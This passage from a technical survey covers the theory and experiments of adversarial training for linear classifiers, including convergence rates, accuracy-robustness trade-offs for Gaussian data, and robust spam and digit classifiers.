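If the adversary leaves only a small robust margin γ_ε, the learner needs a longer weight vector to get the same loss. With η = 1 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the vector's length is 8.5 for γ_ε = 1 and 40 for γ_ε = 0.01. If γ_ε is about 1/√T, the length grows in proportion to √T instead of ln T.

Li and colleagues get the 1/√T rate by making the budget depend on the planned number of steps, but a fixed budget below γ only multiplies the length by a constant. Setting the budget close to γ requires knowing γ, and a budget above γ changes the problem, because the loss then has a finite minimiser. On separable data, Euclidean adversarial training reaches the same classifier that ordinary training would eventually find, but sooner.

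For attacks measured in other norms, Li and colleagues show that gradient descent on the worst-case loss converges to the direction with the maximum robust margin, which ordinary training generally does not find. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) speeds up this convergence by dividing each step by the current loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls. For the exponential loss on n examples under Euclidean attacks, the robust margin after T steps is within order ln(n)/T of its maximum, or ln(n)/T² with momentum. These rates match those of the best methods on unmodified data. The analysis does not extend to per-feature bounds.

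### Per-feature attacks and any constant step size

Per-feature bounds are harder to analyse because the sum of absolute weights has a kink wherever a weight is zero. A learner can't avoid these kinks after the first step, since the best direction often has weights of exactly zero. Li and colleagues' result holds only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features, which are too small to be practical.

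*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* removes that restriction. For logistic regression on data that stay separable under attack, gradient descent from zero converges to the maximum robust margin direction with any constant step size. The error in the direction after t steps is of order ln ln t/ln t, which improves on the earlier rate of 1/√(ln t).

The proof splits the weights into a component along the best direction and a perpendicular remainder. Every attacked example scores at least γ_ε along the best direction, so each step increases the first component, which grows at least like ln t. To bound the remainder, the proof compares the learned classifier with a reference classifier that has the same first component and a suitably chosen remainder. Convexity limits the distance between the two, and the remainder grows no faster than ln ln t.

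Two training examples show that the rate can't be improved. Both have positive labels, at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the attack budget is 0.25. If both weights are positive, the attack moves the examples to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). The best direction is (1, 0). Both examples keep increasing the first weight, which grows like 4 ln t. The second example also increases the second weight, in steps that shrink roughly as 1/t and shrink further as that weight grows. These steps add up to about 4 ln ln t, so the error in the direction, which is the ratio of the second weight to the first, is about ln ln t/ln t.

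The ratio falls extremely slowly, from 0.28 after a thousand steps to 0.19 after a million and 0.12 after a trillion. This doesn't reduce robust accuracy here, because any classifier with two positive weights already classifies both examples correctly under every permitted attack. Only the improvement from a robust classifier to the most robust one is slow.

### A data set for every time budget

The same paper has a more worrying result about the loss. For any per-feature budget ε between 0 and 2 and any planned number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a data set, separable under attack, on which the worst-case loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever constant step size the learner uses.

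The data set is a single positive example. Its first feature is 2, and it has 16T⁴ further features, each equal to 1/(4T²). The small features are far below the budget, so the adversary can reverse every one of them, and the best robust classifier uses only the first. Gradient descent has no good step size for this example:

- With small steps, the first weight grows too slowly. The worst-case margin after T steps is at most 4ηT, so the loss has barely moved if η is small enough to avoid the second problem.
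- With large steps, the small weights jump back and forth across zero. The first step makes each of them slightly positive. The adversary's pull of ε then outweighs the feature's own push, and the next step sends the weight to about −ηε. The step after that brings it back to just above zero.

Each small weight has little effect, but there are so many that together they outweigh the first weight. Even when they are close to zero, they reduce the worst-case margin by at least ηεT²/2, while the first weight adds at most 4ηT. The negative margin keeps the gradient large, so the weights keep jumping.

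The constant in the theorem is ln(1 + ε/192), about 0.005 for ε = 1. It is this small because the bound must also hold for the shortest runs the theorem covers. For ε = 1 and T = 10,000, the steps of the proof show that the loss starts at 0.69 and is still at least 0.66 at the end. The theorem rules out a guarantee that would hold for all separable data after a fixed number of steps. It doesn't imply that training will fail on images or email, because the example for these values of ε and T has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ features, far more than any real data set.

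This is consistent with another result in the paper, that the loss on any given separable data set falls as about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The constant in that rate depends on the data and grows with ε√d, the length of the largest permitted perturbation, which is about 4εT² in the one-example construction. Training long enough on fixed data drives the loss to zero, but for any number of steps chosen in advance, there is a data set on which the loss hasn't yet begun to fall.

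In the one-example data set, the loss also increases at infinitely many steps, even though it tends to zero. Earlier research on ordinary logistic regression found that the loss eventually falls at every step, and that a step size proportional to T can lower it at a rate of about 1/T². Neither result holds in general under per-feature attacks. Charles and colleagues' bound for Euclidean attacks is unaffected, because it depends on γ − ε and not on the number of features.

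### Moving the kinks into a constraint

Subgradient descent has trouble with per-feature attacks because it only ever sees the slope on one side of a kink. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, reformulate the problem so that the function to be minimised has no kinks at all. They add one variable, here called q (they call it t), which stands in for the adversary's effect on the margin:

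minimise over w and q: average of f(yᵢw·xᵢ − ρq), subject to ρq ≥ ε‖w‖*.

The constant ρ only sets the scale of q. The loss f falls as the margin grows, so raising q above what the constraint requires can only increase the loss. At any solution, ρq can therefore be set to ε‖w‖*, which recovers the worst-case loss. The objective is smooth if f is smooth, as the logistic loss and the squared hinge loss are. The plain hinge loss isn't smooth because it has its own kink.

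The solver takes an ordinary gradient step in w and q together. If the new point violates the constraint, the solver replaces it with the nearest point that satisfies it, an operation known as projection. For a Euclidean budget, a short formula gives this point. For per-feature bounds, the projection lowers the absolute value of every weight by ετ, stopping at zero, and raises q by ρτ. The number τ is the solution of

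Σⱼ max(0, |wⱼ| − ετ) = (ρ/ε)(q + ρτ),

where w and q are the values before projection. (The main text of the paper omits the factor ρ/ε, but the appendix includes it.) Sorting the weights by size is enough to find τ, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Suppose ε = 0.5, ρ = 1, and a gradient step gives w = (1, 0.05) and q = 0.3. The constraint requires q to be at least 0.525. Solving the equation gives τ = 0.16, and the projection moves the point to w = (0.92, 0) and q = 0.46. The projection sets the small weight to exactly zero, whereas a subgradient step would probably have jumped past zero.

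On the one-example data set, with ε = 1, ρ = √5 and the step size of 0.4 recommended in Ribeiro and colleagues' analysis, the projection returns every small weight to zero at every step, so only the first weight grows. After 10,000 steps the worst-case loss is about 0.0003, whereas subgradient descent with a constant step size can't get below 0.66 in the same number of steps.

Smoothness also improves the general guarantees:

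| Method | Gap to the minimum after t steps |
|---|---|
| Subgradient descent on the worst-case loss | 1/√t |
| Projected gradient descent | 1/t |
| Projected gradient descent with momentum | 1/t² |
| Projected steps on one random example at a time | 1/√t |
| The same with SAGA | 1/t |

SAGA stores the latest gradient for each example and uses the stored values to reduce the noise from sampling. Constants aside, a gap of 0.0001 would take 100 million steps at the first rate, 10,000 at the second and 100 at the third. Charles and colleagues showed that subgradient descent often does better than 1/√t on separable data, so the table exaggerates the difference there. With a smooth objective, the solver can also try a long step and halve it until the loss falls as much as expected, so the step size doesn't need tuning.

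Multi-step attacks, which are common in training neural networks, don't improve on single-step attacks for linear classifiers, because a single step already finds the exact worst perturbation. Methods that use more extensive attack searches therefore reduce to the method in the first row of the table.

### Measured convergence and running times

Ribeiro and colleagues' main classification test used 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, with a per-feature budget of 0.01. The projected methods converged faster than subgradient descent, both with full gradients and with one example at a time. Momentum also helped, and SAGA's error seemed to shrink by a constant factor with each pass through the data, faster than the guaranteed 1/t rate.

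These comparisons count steps or passes, not seconds. The classification timings, which come from artificial data with ten examples per feature, compare the new methods only with each other. In these timings, the methods that use one example at a time slowed quickly as the data grew, partly because they perform a projection for every example and the projection code was less efficient than the gradient code. Ribeiro and colleagues still recommend SAGA when there are many training examples, and momentum with an automatic step size otherwise.

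The most striking running times are for regression, where the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error. One problem was to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic features. The new solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex optimisation, had not converged after a day. Another comparison, also for regression, gives running times in seconds:

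| Number of parameters | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with the commercial solver MOSEK | New solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

For regression, the extra variable doesn't make the squared-error problem smooth, so Ribeiro and colleagues instead solve a sequence of weighted least-squares problems with a squared penalty on the weights. In one test, this method came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum in 100 iterations, whereas ordinary gradient descent was still 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000. Someone training a spam filter should not expect the same speed-up from the classification solver. Its advantages so far are better guarantees and faster convergence per step.

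## How much accuracy on unmodified data robustness costs in theory

Minimising the worst-case loss can lower accuracy on unmodified inputs, leave it unchanged or raise it. The change can be calculated exactly if the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and the calculation shows what causes any drop in accuracy.

### Error rates for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and have means +μ and −μ, and every feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, the best intercept is 0. The margin of a random example is then Gaussian, with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖. The classifier makes an error when the margin is negative, so

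clean error = Φ(−w·μ/‖w‖),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε times the dual norm, which gives

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖*)/‖w‖).

In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) prove a version of both formulas that also allows correlated or unequal noise. Only the direction of w matters, and the clean error is lowest when w points along μ.

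### The best weights under per-feature bounds

With per-feature bounds, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. If each weight has the same sign as its feature's mean, the numerator in the robust error is

w·μ − ε‖w‖* = Σⱼ |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε).

Putting weight on a feature with |μⱼ| below ε lowers this sum and makes w longer, so its best weight is 0. The best weights for the other features are proportional to |μⱼ| − ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The robust-optimal classifier therefore shrinks every mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) that these weights remain the best linear choice when one class is more common than the other.

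Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, sixteen features each have a mean of 0.5, and the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.6. The weights that minimize error on unmodified data equal the means, so w·μ = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2.83. The clean error is Φ(−2.83), or about 0.2%. The absolute weights add up to 10, so the attack lowers every margin by 6, and the robust error is Φ(−2/2.83), or 24%.

The robust-optimal classifier uses only the first feature. Its clean error is Φ(−2), about 2.3%, and its robust error is Φ(−1.4), about 8.1%. It ignores the sixteen weak features, although together they are as informative as the first (16 × 0.5² = 2²). The attack can move each weak feature's mean from 0.5 to −0.1, so relying on them makes the classifier worse under attack.

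A more flexible classifier would not help. The adversary can shift the two classes towards each other until the strong feature has means of ±1.4 and the weak features have means of 0. No classifier can tell the shifted classes apart with an error below Φ(−1.4), and only the linear classifier that uses the strong feature alone reaches this error.

Training minimises a loss instead of an error rate, but Dobriban and colleagues show that, with unlimited data from these classes and no intercept, minimising the worst-case logistic loss still gives the robust-optimal direction. This is because, for a given length of w, both the loss and the robust error are lowest when w·μ − ε‖w‖* is highest. For the same reason, a squared-norm penalty changes the length of w but not its direction, so raising the penalty's coefficient λ can't make this classifier more robust.

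### Choosing ε means choosing a trade-off

A learner can also train with a smaller budget than the adversary has. In the 17-feature example, the results against an adversary with a budget of 0.6 are:

| Budget used in training | Clean error | Robust error at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 24.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.28% | 17.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.76% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.28% | 8.1% |

The first step adds 0.04 percentage points to the clean error and takes 6.7 points off the robust error. The last step adds 1.5 points to the clean error and takes only 2.3 points off the robust error. The clean error starts at its minimum, so a small change in the direction of the weights barely raises it, but the same change immediately lowers the robust error.

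No linear classifier can beat this family of compromises on both error rates at once. Each best compromise maximises some weighted average of w·μ/‖w‖, which determines the clean error, and (w·μ − ε‖w‖*)/‖w‖, which determines the robust error. (This follows because both numerators are concave in w.) If the robust part has weight t, the average is

(w·μ − tε‖w‖*)/‖w‖,

which is the quantity that training with a budget of tε maximises. Every best compromise therefore corresponds to a training budget between 0 and the adversary's budget.

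The right compromise depends on how often attacks occur. If the adversary attacks 10% of inputs with a budget of 0.6, the overall error is 2.6% for the clean-optimal classifier, 2.9% for the one trained with a budget of 0.6 and 1.7% for the one trained with 0.4. Overestimating the adversary's budget can also lead to more errors. Even if the adversary attacks every input, the clean-optimal classifier makes fewer errors than the one trained for 0.6 when the real budget is below about 0.33.

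### Why a Euclidean bound can remove the trade-off

With a Euclidean budget, ‖w‖* is the same as ‖w‖, so the robust error becomes

Φ(−(w·μ/‖w‖ − ε)).

The attack now subtracts the same ε for every direction of w, so the direction with the lowest clean error also has the lowest robust error, and there is no trade-off. In the 17-feature example, a Euclidean budget of 0.6 raises the error of the clean-optimal classifier from 0.2% to 1.3%, and no other classifier does better.

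Moving all 17 features by 0.6 changes the input by a Euclidean distance of 2.47. If the adversary can make any change up to that length, even the best classifier has a robust error of 36%.

The two directions coincide here because every feature is equally noisy. Suppose instead that two features have means of 2 and 0.5 and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and that the Euclidean budget is 1. The second feature has a smaller mean but much less noise, so the clean-optimal classifier gives it more than six times the weight of the first. This classifier has a clean error of 0.07% and a robust error of 77%. The robust-optimal classifier gives the second feature only about half the weight of the first, and has a clean error of 1.2% and a robust error of 13%.

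*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified data by a fixed amount in some Gaussian settings, and does not lower it in others.

The loss of accuracy on unmodified data also depends on whether the classifier must withstand every perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies linear regression with Gaussian features under a weaker, probabilistic requirement, which lets a model fail on a small share of perturbations. As the number of features grows, the loss vanishes under this requirement but not under the worst-case one.

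### Data on which high clean accuracy rules out robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which no classifier, linear or not, can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. As in Balcan and colleagues' simulated data, the first feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and the other d features are weak and Gaussian. Here each weak feature has mean ηy, where η is small, and standard deviation 1.

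The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so with η = 3/√d it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can move each feature by 2η can change the weak features' means from ηy to −ηy, so that these features look like those of the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most a, its robust accuracy is at most

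a × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy if the budget is below 1.

The bound holds because attacked inputs of one class can look exactly like unmodified inputs of the other. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct first feature has the same distribution as an unmodified input with label −1 and a wrong first feature. A classifier that labels these unmodified inputs correctly must mislabel the attacked ones. With p = 0.95, the first feature is wrong for only 5% of unmodified inputs but correct for 95% of attacked ones. Each point of clean accuracy gained on the 5% can therefore lower robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

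Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training produces the fragile solution. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine trained this way, with weights of length 1, has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. If it is trained to minimise the worst-case loss instead, both accuracies equal p.

How much clean accuracy a robust classifier gives up depends on how well the robust features predict the label on their own. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, use a version of the data in which the first feature is also Gaussian, with mean y. Suppose the noise is 0.3, there are 1,200 weak features with η = 0.05, and the adversary's budget is 0.1. The clean-optimal classifier again has a robust accuracy below 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a robust accuracy of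 99.87% and a clean accuracy of 99.96%, which is at most 0.04 percentage points below the clean-optimal classifier's.

Another response is that the classifiers are too simple. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), Nakkiran proved a similar conflict for linear classifiers on a particular problem and attributed it to their simplicity. Morris and colleagues study classifiers that can take any shape and prove that the decision boundary of the most robust one stays within a distance of order √ε of the clean-optimal boundary, or of order ε if the clean-optimal boundary is smooth enough.

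This result bounds a distance, and its constant depends on the data, so it is most informative for small budgets. The conflict between accuracy and robustness remains when the budget is large enough to reverse many features. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies to all classifiers, linear or not, and in the 17-feature example the most robust classifier of any kind is linear.

### When one class is rare

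Unequal class sizes create a trade-off even under a Euclidean bound with equal noise. Let π be the share of positive examples and q = ln((1 − π)/π). Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for ε below ‖μ‖, the most robust classifier predicts the positive class when

(1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ > q/2.

Without an adversary, the factor in brackets is 1. The attack leaves the direction unchanged but moves the threshold further towards the rare class. It brings the classes closer together, so the features are less informative about the label and the class sizes have more influence.

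One of their examples has ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% positive examples. The formula gives these results:

| Classifier | Threshold for x·μ | Clean error | Robust error | Unmodified positives detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-optimal | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| Robust-optimal | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |

The robust-optimal classifier makes fewer errors under attack mainly by labelling more inputs as the common class. If the rare class is malware, that may be the wrong choice, because this classifier misses almost two thirds of the malware even without an attack. The clean-optimal classifier does slightly worse under attack than labelling every input as the common class, which has an error of 20%. An operator who cares more about missed malware than about false alarms should weight the errors accordingly before looking for the most robust classifier.

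Nonlinear classifiers can't avoid this trade-off either. Dobriban and colleagues show that for any classifier, there is a linear one with its weight vector along μ whose clean and robust errors are both at least as low. Their proof uses the fact that, under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability of any equally probable region when it is expanded to include every point within ε of it. The region where a classifier makes errors therefore grows least under attack if its boundary is flat.

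Dobriban and colleagues also state that minimising any convex worst-case loss gives an intercept of 0 even when the classes are unequal. This can't be right in general, because with ε = 0 it would apply to ordinary logistic regression, which needs a nonzero intercept when one class is more common.

### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows the data distribution. When training data is limited, ordinary training also fits noise, and the penalty that adversarial training adds can reduce this overfitting.

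Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate the combined effect for Gaussian classes. They let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow with n/d fixed, and derive the exact limits of clean and robust accuracy at the end of training. The results depend on whether a linear classifier can still separate the training data under attack. It can if n/d is below a threshold, which falls as the adversary's budget grows. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the course of training with stochastic gradient descent.

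The table shows what happens to clean accuracy as the training budget increases.

| Attack | Training data separable under attack | Training data not separable under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | No change | Rises |
| Per-feature | Falls | Rises at first, then falls |

In simulations with 400 features, the results of gradient descent closely matched these predictions. The problem was hard because the class means had a length of only about 1. Even a learner who knew them exactly would have reached only 84% clean accuracy.

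With unlimited data, a Euclidean budget doesn't change the best direction, so any gain in accuracy on unmodified data must come from less overfitting. Ordinary logistic regression is influenced most by examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary, often because of noise. A larger budget shrinks the weights, which puts all the margins on a nearly straight part of the loss. The examples then have almost equal influence, and the weights point roughly along the average of yᵢxᵢ, a natural estimate of μ. Per-feature bounds also reduce overfitting this way, but at larger budgets they remove weak features that help on unmodified data.

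This simple average can be much less noisy than a trained classifier. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) compares it with training on the ramp loss, a hinge loss capped at 1, under Euclidean attacks. Some of the features are pure noise, and with unlimited data both methods give these features zero weight. In one benchmark with a large but finite sample, the variance of these weights is almost thirty times as high for the ramp loss as for the average, partly because only examples on the sloping part of the ramp affect the fit. With a wider slope, the ramp loss can become the less noisy method.

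Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on images. Adversarial training raised accuracy on unmodified images when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

A classifier can also have low robust accuracy because it was trained on too little data. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.2 and noise of 1, and the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.1. Equal weights are best with or without the attack, so there is no trade-off when the distribution is known.

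A learner with only one example can use yx as the weights. The noise in these weights mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the features of a new input, and the clean error is about 0.004%. The damage an adversary can do depends on the absolute size of every weight, so the noise does not cancel under attack. The weights average about 0.81 in absolute size, although the true means are only 0.2, and the robust error is above 99.9%. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over ten examples reduces the noise enough to lower the robust error to about 0.4%.

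*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) shows that this gap is not specific to one learning method. In its Gaussian model, one example is enough to reach a low clean error, but significantly more examples are needed to reach a low robust error under per-feature attacks. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, puts the number needed at order √d or more.

The additional examples do not need labels. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap in this model. A classifier with a low clean error can label most of them correctly, and the learner can then average them as before. This works only if the unlabelled examples are unmodified, since the same classifier would mislabel attacked ones.

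Khim and Loh bound how far the expected worst-case loss on new data can exceed the average on the training data, and their result shows how the choice of norm affects the amount of data needed. If the learner considers only weights with ‖w‖* of at most M, the adversary adds εM/√n to the bound. With a Euclidean budget, weight vectors of length 1 have M = 1, so the added term is ε/√n. With per-feature bounds, the absolute weights in a vector of length 1 can add up to as much as √d, so the term can reach ε√(d/n). If the weights are sparse, with only k of them nonzero, the term is at most ε√(k/n).

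## Experiments with simulated attacks on digits, spam and malware

Nobody knows the true class means and variances of emails or images, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much robust training helps or hurts accuracy on them. They usually train a robust classifier and an ordinary one on unmodified data, alter the test examples according to a fixed rule, and compare the errors. A good result shows that the classifier resists changes made by that rule, but it is weak evidence about other attacks or about whether a real attacker could make those changes in practice.

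A fair comparison also requires tuning λ for the ordinary classifier. The worst-case loss works partly as a penalty on the weights, and raising λ is a simpler way to get a stronger penalty. Without this tuning, the robust classifier may do better only because it is better regularised.

### Deleted pixels and words

In 2006, Globerson and Roweis tested their deletion program on 12 pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked pairs that an ordinary support vector machine got wrong more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. They then deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each of 300 test images, and repeated the experiment with 20 random samples. They reported the results only as plots, which show that the robust classifier's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's as the number of deletions grew.

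The deletions were random, which makes this a mild attack. Randomly deleting 150 of an image's 784 pixels removes about a fifth of the ink. Deletions chosen to do the most damage are far worse. When Globerson and Roweis let the adversary pick 50 pixels to delete, it made a 5 resemble a 3 and a 9 resemble a 7. They didn't measure error rates under targeted deletions, so their results apply better to failing camera pixels than to a deliberate attacker.

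They chose K, the number of deletions the classifier is trained to withstand, separately for each pair of digits and each number of deleted pixels, using 200 held-out images with the same number of random deletions as the test images. The best K grew with the number of deleted pixels but stayed below it. For 4 against 7 with 50 deletions, the error stopped falling at K = 25, probably because 25 well-chosen deletions do at least as much damage as 50 random ones.

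Tuning both methods on the same held-out images is fair, but it assumes the learner knows how heavy the attack will be. The robust method also has one more setting to tune, K. With K = 0 it is the ordinary support vector machine, so a search that includes 0 can't do worse than that machine on the held-out images.

The two spam tests used even less training data, with 50 messages for training, 200 for tuning and 300 for testing. One data set was SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and the other was 5,000 emails with 185 features from one author's mailbox. On SpamBase, the robust classifier beat the support vector machine even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that this happened either because the data change over time or because the support vector machine overfits. Overfitting seems more likely, because there were fewer training messages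 than features. The theory for Gaussian classes also predicts that robust training can help on unmodified data when examples are scarce.

On the mailbox data, the robust classifier did better with up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, both methods had an error rate of 40%, the share of spam in the data, which is the same as letting every message through.

Dekel and colleagues ran a harder test in 2009, in which an adversary chose which features to delete. They compared their classifiers with a support vector machine and an improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method, tuning each on held-out data. On SpamBase, their classifiers and the improved method were about equally accurate, and both beat the support vector machine. On 45 pairs of digits from MNIST and 45 from another set of digit images, their classifiers beat both other methods. Dekel and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping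 information in many pixels, which lets a classifier spread its weight among them.

The MNIST result depends on the values Dekel and colleagues assigned to pixels in the deletion budget, which they based on how much each pixel reveals about the label. When they gave every pixel the same value, even a small budget let the adversary defeat all the methods. They defend unequal values by suggesting that a designer could use more reliable sensors for the important pixels. That makes sense for cameras, but nothing comparable makes a spammer's most revealing words harder to remove. Their spam result doesn't have this weakness, because most SpamBase features had similar values.

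An artificial data set shows most clearly what the method protects against. Dekel and colleagues took 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two features that were exact copies of the label. They trained on half of the examples. When they removed both copies from the test data, the support vector machine's error rose from 0 to 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put almost all its weight on the copies. The robust classifier's error was 22%, near the minimum of about 20% that the label noise allows.

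### Telling 3s from 7s

In 2014, an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues raised logistic regression's error on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They derived the worst-case loss for this model but gave no results for training on it. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* points out a mistake in their formula, which multiplies the adversary's term by the label. For examples labelled −1, the term then rewards large weights instead of penalising them.

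Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training reduced a neural network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) repeated the 3-against-7 test with stronger ordinary regularisation and with adversarial training. The attack in the table changes each pixel by 0.25. L1 is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 is a penalty on their Euclidean length.

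| Training method | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original model | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, starting from random weights | about 4% | 64% |
| L2 penalty, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L1 penalty, starting from random weights | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

Adversarial training reduces the error under attack by 70 points compared with the original model, but an L1 penalty alone reduces it by 56 points at about the same clean error. An experimenter who compared adversarial training only with the original model would credit the worst-case loss with much of the improvement that ordinary regularisation can achieve. The remaining 14-point advantage of the worst-case loss fits the theory that a penalty inside the loss is wasted less on examples that are already safe.

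An even stronger L1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%, lower than with adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* gives no clean error for that model, so it isn't clear which method better balances the two kinds of error.

Adversarial training reached the same weights from every starting point, as expected for a convex objective. For the easier task of telling 0 from 1, Balcan and colleagues got about 80% robust accuracy with nearly the same budget, compared with 71% here.

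The 2018 paper nevertheless recommends the L2 penalty, mainly because of a second attack, which sets a few pixels to full brightness instead of changing every pixel slightly. Changing about 20 pixels this way made the adversarially trained model no better than chance. The ordinary model resisted this attack but not the one that changes every pixel, and the model with an L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both.

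The second attack exploits the sparse weights that per-feature bounds encourage. When a classifier relies on only a few pixels, an adversary who can change those pixels completely needs to change only a few. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair, though, because the experimenters chose the pixels where the adversarially trained model, and a similar one with a strong L1 penalty, had their most extreme weights. An attack based on the ordinary model's weights would have damaged that model more.

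The paper's more general advice, to test several kinds of attack and plot accuracy over a wide range of budgets, is sound because a defence that does well at one budget for one norm can fail with other budgets or norms.

Some of the mistakes in this test may also not really be mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues said that a person would not see any connection between the perturbation and 3s and 7s. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disagrees, because the perturbation is visible and looks roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The resemblance is clearer for regularised models, whose weights follow the shapes of the digits more closely. In the 2018 experiments, attacks on the model with an L2 penalty drew a faint 3 over images of a 7, and the experimenters found the results ambiguous even to people. Some of that model's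 59% error may therefore come from images whose correct label is no longer obvious. With a budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image grey, adversarial training failed altogether.

Liu and Chawla's 2010 digit test can't settle questions like these. They played their max-min game on six pairs of digits and reported that each game reached equilibrium within 50 rounds. Their evidence is mostly visual, such as the changes in the weights for telling 2 from 6 during the game. These changes confirm that the learner responded to the attack, but they don't show how many errors the new weights would prevent. Given the algorithm's stopping rule, stopping within 50 rounds also doesn't prove that a game reached equilibrium.

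### Spam that moves towards legitimate mail

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) give a full set of accuracy figures for email and web spam in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*. They trained a support vector machine on the worst-case hinge loss and allowed only the spam to change. In the version that worked best, each feature of a spam message can move part of the way towards its average in legitimate mail. The permitted share of the gap shrinks as the gap grows, because a spammer who changes a message too much defeats its purpose. A setting controls how large an attack is assumed during training.

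The test attack follows a different rule, so that it doesn't favour the robust classifier. It moves each spam example a fixed fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 230 SpamBase emails or 3,500 web pages and averaged over ten runs. The columns give percentage accuracy after spam has moved the stated distance.

| Data and classifier | No move | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
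|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary | 88.4 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 | 59.1 |
| Email, expecting a mild attack | 88.8 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 58.1 |
| Email, expecting a medium attack | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 58.6 |
| Email, expecting a strong attack | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 59.7 |
| Web, ordinary | 87.1 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 | 42.8 |
| Web, expecting a medium attack | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 45.4 |
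| Web, expecting a strong attack | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 47.8 |

In the last column, every spam example has exactly the features of some legitimate one, so no classifier can separate them. At intermediate distances the robust classifiers do much better than the ordinary ones. The gains for email at 50% range from 6 to 9 points, which is well above the noise. (The ordinary classifier scored 76.1% here and 74.2% in a second set of runs, so differences of about two points may be chance.)

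On unmodified web pages, the method keeps its full accuracy only at its mildest settings, although Zhou and colleagues write that it loses none. At the settings they recommend, which prepare for at least a medium attack, it loses between 1.6 and 4.9 points. For email, training for a medium attack lowers accuracy by 1 point when there is no attack and raises it by 8.8 points when spam moves halfway. If spammers either move every message halfway or leave all of them alone, this filter is better on average when they attack more than about 10% of the time. For the filter trained for a strong attack, the threshold is 38%.

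A second version of the method assumes that an attacker can move each feature towards the edge of its range, regardless of what legitimate mail looks like. This assumption can be far too pessimistic. At the two highest settings, the classifier labelled every web page as spam, so its accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength.

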